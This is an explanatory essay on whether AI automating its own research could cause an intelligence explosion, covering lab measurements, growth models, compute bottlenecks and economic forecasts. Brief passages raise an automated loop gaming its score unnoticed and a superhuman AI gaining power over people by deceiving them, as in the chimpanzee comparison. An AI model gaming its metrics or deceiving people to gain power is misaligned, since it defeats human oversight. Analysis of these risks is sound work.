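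*RSI Arena* (2026) tests a larger part of the work. Ten leading models each had six days and the same budget to post-train the same base model, that is, to turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The assistants' benchmark scores only partly agreed with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.73. This matters because an automated loop needs a score to optimize, and it may raise that score in ways that users would hardly notice.

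AI also helps design chips. Google's AlphaChip, for example, arranges a chip's components. But a better design is only useful once a factory has made the chips, so Chan and colleagues expect the fastest feedback to come from software.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tested a little of this by asking a publicly available AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI carried out the whole process from that one request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but that there is less direct evidence that it could create a significantly more capable successor on its own.

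### How the companies measure automation

Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that Claude does the work and people supervise it only at a high level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the same measurements as showing that more than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. Both categories come from a scale of automation designed by Epoch AI.

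Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on how well they judge Claude's contribution. Even if Claude finished its 26% instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming everything else took as long as before. AI's help with the remaining work may therefore speed up research more than the part it leads.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set research priorities. But in October, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, so the system presumably needs help with much of its longer work.

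Both companies count tasks, but a research project is more than a series of tasks. Chan and colleagues cite an early attempt at a whole project, in which an automated system came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than in the main programme.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Measures of automation don't show whether the models are improving faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for such an acceleration. For the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

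Anthropic's earlier assessments found no sustained twofold acceleration. In early November 2026, the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. A few days later, METR published the results of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

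The central estimate is just short of two, and the interval extends well to either side, so this is a matter of judgement. The evidence does supersede the earlier finding as a description of where Anthropic stands. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it attributes most of it to AI. AI's effect could still be fairly modest. If AI produced just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have been about 1.45 times the old rate, and AI would have made research about 30% faster.

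Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive on average. If they were right, that increase has so far come with less than a twofold gain in progress. Part of the gap may exist because the newest model had been available for only a small part of the year. People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. One influential 2025 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. A researcher who writes programs twelve times as fast may also still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

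METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted material on this point, so outsiders can't fully check METR's finding. He and Cotra both say a naive extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement or superintelligence within about a year. That extrapolation uses one year of data from one company whose training compute was still growing, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI were the only input that kept improving.

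### Returns to software research

Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β from the previous section is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Davidson and Eth argued in 2025 that r may well be above 1. In a follow-up the same year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4, which gives no explosion, to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into the same time.

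Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one of the three areas is therefore clearly above the threshold.

Chan and colleagues use these results to work out how fast progress might accelerate. They average the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39, and the calculation runs as follows:

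- Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate becomes 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as high.
- Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
- If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, nine doublings take about 17 months.
- Progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth takes about five weeks.

The calculation starts from today's speed, so it leaves out any sudden jump when AI takes over the research. But its value for λ is hard to believe, because it is above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model and would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months. That acceleration also requires efficiency to improve nearly 4,000-fold instead of under 400-fold, which makes it more likely that progress would hit some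 limit first.

One possible reason for the high value is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce. Chan and colleagues warn that the historical estimates may attribute gains to researchers that came from more compute, which would make r too high. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in each area. This could also make r too high or too low, depending on whether they defined the field too narrowly or too widely.

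Other errors could make estimates of r too low. Most cover only pretraining and omit improvements to post-training and scaffolds. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains from capability gains. Efficiency lets a company run more copies of the AI it has, while capability lets AI take on tasks it couldn't do before. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress, however many copies there are.

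### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop now, while people still do part of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than what they call an intelligence explosion, in which ability becomes infinite in finite time.

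Their basic model has two loops. Existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find better ones, and better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

(effect of algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) > 1

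Suppose the first effect is 0.3, the second is 2 and the third is 0.4. The total is 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1, so progress accelerates. If a shortage of chips lowers the third effect to 0.3, the total drops to 0.9 and progress slows. This total works like the exponent p in the growth equation, but it can change over time.

To fill in real numbers, the authors rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

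(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they use the finding that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The remaining term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make research at least 15% or so more productive.

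The paper compares this with a rough estimate from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

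This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The paper lists several estimates of that rate and uses a threefold improvement each year. The table shows what the paper's condition requires when only this rate changes.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, at the largest scale | 18% |
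| 3-fold | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training and use | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of training and use | 7% |

At the tenfold rate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. Ho estimated that rate in 2026, so it isn't an outlier from an earlier period. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the required gain again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

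The 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful, so the latest gains may be larger. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain to METR, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% per point, productivity doubles every five points, so if the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, the staff's answers would put the loop above the threshold. But these are informal answers about people's own productivity, and research effort in the model of the loop also includes compute. A randomised trial of how much research teams achieve with different AI models would be a much better test, but no company has published one.

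Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose two algorithms each account for half of an AI system's running cost, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they cut that algorithm's cost to zero, the system would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI is better at some parts of model training than others. They also think acceleration may remain narrow, with rapid progress in programming, mathematics and other work a computer can check, and much slower progress elsewhere.

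In another feedback loop, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop could produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so, but the acceleration would be slower because it requires building chips and data centres.

### Whether compute for experiments will run short

The main objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have used expensive chips to train a model with it. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

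Whitfill and Wu express this in terms of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, and an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, extra thinking achieves less and less while compute stays fixed. An explosion would then require discoveries to become so much easier as research advanced that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

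They estimate the elasticity from what companies actually bought. As compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily substitute one for the other should use much more compute per person. For each company and year, they compare the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024.

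They get opposite answers from two versions of the model:

- If the input is simply compute, the elasticity is 2.58. A 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages leads companies to use about 2.6% more compute per person, so the two are easy to substitute.
- If the input is the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

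The results differ because compute became cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so much that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The second version is more realistic if researchers have to test their ideas at full size.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the dispute. The authors didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes, so one of the second version's two inputs doesn't vary. The authors acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. OpenAI's figure for 2024 is also in dispute. A later Epoch AI estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, puts experiments at 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute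 and final training runs at 10%.

The usual reply to the compute objection is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests and learn from smaller models. If researchers could reliably predict full-size results from models a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one. Chan and colleagues point out that such predictions already work for some questions, because a model's performance often improves with size in a regular way.

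This reply is convincing about how much progress a given stock of chips allows, but less convincing about an explosion. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed thousandfold saving speeds up research without changing the condition for explosive growth. For an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and at some point an experiment may be too small to show anything about the largest models. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, but the problem remains because they also let a company train a more powerful model with the same chips, and full-size experiments grow with the model.

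There is also some evidence that important algorithms bring their full benefit only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but fairly small ones with less. If this is typical, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them.

Newer evidence about the trade-off comes from OpenAI, which asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. So researchers would currently accept fewer experiments in exchange for more help with thinking and programming. The answers don't show whether they would still make that trade if they had a hundred times as much help and the same number of chips.

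### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what risks and rules the researchers expected.

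Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. In 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews, while data came up in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is recognising good ideas, since AI can already generate plenty of ideas.

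Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from present systems to automated research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers attributed their view to seeing progress up close and watching earlier objections fail. Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and benefit from exaggeration. Participants also said that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which could produce the same division even if neither side had better evidence.

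The numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because only about one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed, and the interviewers found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before most of the progress in coding agents described above. Forecasts from the same period now look cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave an 8% chance.

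A year later, more than twenty researchers signed the paper by Chan and colleagues. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Their main claim is that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen within months or less. The endorsement carries some weight because it extends well beyond the companies that would profit. But Davidson and Eth are also among the authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

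One estimate of how large an automated workforce could be is based on the amount of text AI can generate. OpenAI has enough chips to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models in one set of research tests used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which may be optimistic for the first such systems.

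They acknowledge that there is little evidence on what could slow the loop down. They call the evidence on compute mixed and don't know of any data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would matter. After 2028, the supply of new text on the internet will be too small to support even the present rate of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, but it isn't known how far this extends to other fields.

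Time may be an obstacle even if AI does all the thinking. The longest training runs take three months or more, which limits how short Ord's generation time can become. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could keep improving one model through post-training, or find ways to reach the same ability with less training, but they have no direct evidence of how much time either method would save. Overall, they judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

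## How far greater intelligence would change the world outside the computer

A faster feedback loop would at first improve only software. It would change hospitals, farms and factories only if the fifth step of the argument also holds, that greater intelligence gives greater power over the physical world. Urban thinks this step is obvious. In the half of his essay that Gizmodo republished, he reasons that if human brains could invent wifi, something a thousand or a billion times smarter should be able to arrange every atom in the world as it likes. He expects that it could also end hunger and control the weather.

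### Human dominance over other animals

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but there are only a few hundred thousand of them and more than eight billion humans. Their survival now depends on what people do with their forests. Enthusiasts conclude that a moderate difference in brains can produce an enormous difference in power, and that physical strength can't make up for it. If so, a machine that exceeds our intelligence by as much as we exceed that of chimpanzees could decide our future in the same way.

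Human history complicates this comparison. People with brains much like ours lived as hunter-gatherers for well over 100,000 years, and their numbers stayed small. Steam engines, vaccines and aircraft came only in the last few centuries, without any comparable change in the brain. Most of the growth in human power therefore came from larger populations, knowledge that each generation passed on, and institutions such as states, markets and universities.

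Individual intelligence can achieve surprisingly little without inherited knowledge. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the local Yandruwandha people found plenty to eat. The explorers knew that the Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely. The Yandruwandha didn't need to be more intelligent than the explorers to do this, because they had learned the method from their parents.

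But chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate knowledge and have accumulated very little. Human intelligence seems to have been necessary for human power, even though it took over 100,000 years to have its full effect.

The usual reply is that machines wouldn't have to wait so long, because they could start with what made people powerful. A company could run millions of copies of a model that had already learned from much of what people have written. Urban expects computers to cooperate far better than people, since copies wouldn't necessarily have conflicting opinions or interests. The machines could also use existing institutions to order goods, rent equipment and hire people.

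This reply is convincing about numbers and knowledge, but less so about institutions. Money in an account is useful only while banks honour it, and an order works only if people obey it. A machine could gain such power if people gave it access or it deceived them, so the outcome depends partly on what people do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power for this reason. They think people can let AI become very capable while limiting what it can do to the world on its own.

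### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how inexpensive intellectual work by AI could change the physical world. AI takes over research, which speeds up technology of every kind, including robotics. AI then directs people, and later robots, to build more robots, power plants and chip factories. The extra chips and power let companies run more AI.

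Their main forecast is "a century in a decade". They think it more likely than not that, soon after AI systems as a whole match human researchers, the world will make a hundred years of technological progress within ten. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as quickly. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

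Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In the cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, because algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the compute for running AI doubles. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold each year. Over ten years, AI research effort would grow about ten-million-fold in the cautious scenario and about a hundred-trillion-fold in the aggressive one.

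To work out how much effort is needed, they use Jones's research equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The calculation runs roughly as follows:

- Because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times as much effort.
- Because ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain that speed. Over ten years, this is a 29-fold increase.
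- Together, the two factors require about 620 times as much effort by the end of the decade.

The cautious scenario easily exceeds this and would bring over 300 years of progress. But the calculation treats research as pure thinking, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a version that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs, such as laboratories, a weight of 0.3. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking would have to increase roughly 7,000-fold. They round this up to 10,000-fold to allow for such limits, and the cautious scenario still provides a thousand times more than that.

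MacAskill and Moorhouse also report a less favourable model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which a growing share of the remaining research has to be done in sequence. In this model, ten million times as many researchers raise productivity growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%. That is still 13 times as fast, but the figure doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find, and they admit that the case is then less clear.

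They also answer that average progress can be fast even if some fields hardly advance. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology could supply a century's worth of progress without any advance in medicine. This makes the forecast easier to satisfy, but it also means the forecast supports the fifth step less, because such a decade might do little for people's health or material lives.

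### Robots and factories that build more of both

Large physical changes depend on the later part of the route. Until now, machines have needed people to operate and maintain them, so a shortage of workers has limited how many were worth building. If robots could do nearly all of that work, the number of machines could grow without more people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000, the price of the best ones in 2025. Suppose it works almost round the clock and does as much as five workers who each earn $50,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, maintenance and other costs, it earns its owner $225,000 a year and pays for itself in under six months. If the owner spends all the earnings on more robots, the number of robots more than doubles in six months.

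In a second example, automated factories can double their number in two years if they all build new factories. If only three quarters of them build factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year. Many economists use "explosive growth" to mean that world output grows by 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate.

Both examples assume robots with something like human dexterity. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse compared general-purpose robots to an extremely drunk person. They expect that AI will solve the problem of controlling the robots and that mass production will lower their price. If the price falls by 20% each time total production doubles, as it has for solar panels, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut the price of a robot from $100,000 to about $2,500.

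The robot example also assumes that the return stays high. As robots became common, each additional one would do less valuable work, while land, minerals and building permits would become scarcer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that building enough solar panels to raise world energy use a hundredfold would take about 20 billion tons of copper if panels used as much copper as they do today. That is three times their estimate of all copper reserves and other resources, so growth on this scale would require lower-grade ores or a substitute for copper. These limits are far above present production, which could double many times before reaching them.

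They cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as evidence that complex machines could in principle reproduce very quickly. But flies eat food that other organisms have made, while a robot factory would have to start with ore.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if robots never master some essential physical work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, are harder to automate than chess or algebra. In the model, if growth depends on even one physical task that no amount of computing can automate, human labour remains necessary. This conclusion follows directly from the assumption that such a task exists, and it isn't clear that one does. People do physical work with ordinary muscles and brains, which suggests that a machine could do it too.

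### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers the limits to what greater intelligence could do, field by field, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

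Amodei rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. An air force gains little from extra pilots if it has no more planes, and extra intelligence may likewise achieve little if something else is scarce. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
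- **The need for data.** Particle physicists already have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and public attitudes slow down change, and an AI that respected people wouldn't simply override them.
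- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, and computation requires some minimum amount of energy.

These limits count against Yudkowsky's remark, quoted in Wait But Why, that problems are only ever hard for a particular level of intelligence. He may be right about problems whose answers follow from what people already know, such as open questions in mathematics. But thinking can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. In a chaotic system where errors double every two days, even measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days.

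Amodei thinks intelligence can get around many of these limits over time, for example by designing cell experiments that replace animal experiments. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He expects this to prevent or cure most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan.

He argues that over half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as a new way to edit genes or observe cells. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Many such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI scientists could pursue them at the same time.

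This is a plausible case for more discoveries, though it relies partly on hindsight. People remember the scrappy project that led to a breakthrough and forget similar projects that led nowhere. Some of his medical forecasts are also more optimistic than the trends he cites. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and suggests that AI could reduce them by 95% or more. At that rate, they would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years.

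Others find Amodei too cautious. In LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei answers that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make the effect smaller than people imagine. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very doubtful about 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments would have to fail before the next could succeed.

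### The bottleneck formula

A formula known to engineers as Amdahl's law shows how much slow steps matter. If a share q of a project's time runs s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1/((1 − q) + q/s)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and 90% of the process runs 100 times as fast. That part shrinks from 10.8 years to less than six weeks, but the other 1.2 years remain. The whole process now takes about 16 months, so it is about nine times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

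| Share of time that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In most rows, a larger q matters far more than making the fast part even faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Even if AI does both 100 times as fast, the project ends less than 5% sooner. Amodei assumes a much larger q because he expects AI to design and run experiments as well.

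Human trials commonly take six or seven of the ten to fifteen years it takes to develop a new drug. If AI could speed up everything except these trials, about half of the current development time would remain, so the whole process could become at most about twice as fast. A ninefold speed-up therefore requires much shorter trials.

Better drugs could have shorter trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. In a standard trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. He also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. But infections were so common during the pandemic that researchers quickly learned whether the vaccines worked. A trial of a drug against ageing can't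 be that quick, because researchers have to wait for the volunteers to age before they can measure the drug's effect.

AI could also prevent failed trials. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. If AI could identify the failures in advance, the same number of trials could produce up to ten times as many approved drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this gain because it measures how long a project takes, not how many projects succeed.

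Other delays come from rules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. An AI could prepare the documents in minutes, but it couldn't shorten the notice period unless officials or lawmakers agreed.

The hardest delay to remove is the time an effect takes to appear. If a side effect shows up only after five years, researchers have to wait five years, unless they know of an earlier sign that reliably predicts it. To find out whether a sign is reliable, someone first has to follow patients long enough to see whether the side effect appears.

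Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, adds the strength of bottlenecks to the two quantities in Amdahl's law. Economists measure that strength with the elasticity of substitution. If an input that makes up a share q of spending becomes s times as productive, Amdahl's law gives the rise in output when the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is 1, output rises by a factor of s^q, which grows without limit as s increases.

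MacAskill and Moorhouse's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 assume an elasticity of 1, which measures how easily extra thinking can replace laboratories and experiments. At that elasticity, ten million times as much thinking raises total research input about 80,000-fold, even if nobody builds another laboratory. At an elasticity of 0.5, research input rises only 3.3-fold and progress becomes about 2.5 times as fast. "A century in a decade" therefore depends on the elasticity, and MacAskill and Moorhouse have little direct evidence about it.

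### The economic case for explosive growth

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson argued in detail that AI could cause explosive growth by restarting the old feedback between population and new ideas, because a company can use its income to buy more AI workers.

This might produce such fast growth because the return on robots could be very high. If an economy consists entirely of machines that make more machines, its growth rate is the return on those machines multiplied by the share of the return that owners reinvest. With the 200% yearly return that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for robots, reinvesting 15% of the return gives growth of 30% a year. With an ordinary return of 10%, reinvesting the same share gives only 1.5%.

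Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century was plausible. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reached a similar view in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), after reviewing nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that nobody should be highly confident. They left open how strictly governments would regulate AI and how severe physical bottlenecks would be.

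MacAskill and Moorhouse respond to the objection about regulation by pointing to competition between countries. They argue that if just one country allowed automated industry to grow as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry, and other countries would feel pressure to follow. This is a strong incentive, but the first country would need chips, machinery and minerals from other countries, which could refuse to sell them.

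### Weak links

Charles Jones, who developed the research equation, thinks the effects will come much more slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises his case. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet didn't change the long-run rate. An ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the productivity of the people who use one hasn't risen nearly as much.

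Jones explains this with the idea of weak links. In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals failed in the cold, although thousands of other parts worked. Similarly, in production, a plentiful input can't fully replace a scarce one. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so even free, unlimited software would have a modest effect on total output. In one of his illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19%.

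That figure depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. If half of all inputs become unlimited and the other half stay the same, a standard formula gives a 19% rise in output when the elasticity is 0.2, a doubling when it is 0.5, and a 16-fold increase when it is 0.8. A doubling would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it took ten years, but only 2.3 if it took thirty.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87% of US private-sector productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Most of the gain comes from giving machines more kinds of work, because improving them at the same tasks has limited value when other tasks hold production back. To find out when firms automated each task, they relied on answers from ChatGPT's research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic".

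They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060. In both simulations, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks that need people. Their paper is a preliminary draft. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses an earlier version, in which output would be 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100.

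Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. But he points out that weak links may make harm come sooner, because an attacker can stop a system from working by damaging just one essential part. A bad actor could do great harm with an AI that was superhuman only at programming. Physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, warns that protection against new threats often needs coordinated changes across society, which happen only as fast as institutions can act, even if AI discovers the threats much faster.

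Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will happen sooner than Jones expects. It predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another 2026 model that also allows unlimited growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Economists can therefore agree that weak links exist and still disagree about how long they will last.

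People may continue to limit growth because somebody has to check what AI does. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining 1%, essential human oversight, will limit growth. But by Amdahl's law, output could grow 100-fold before reaching that limit, which would take about 18 years even at 30% a year. Oversight would seriously limit growth much earlier if people had to check every new product or decision, because the amount of checking would grow with output.

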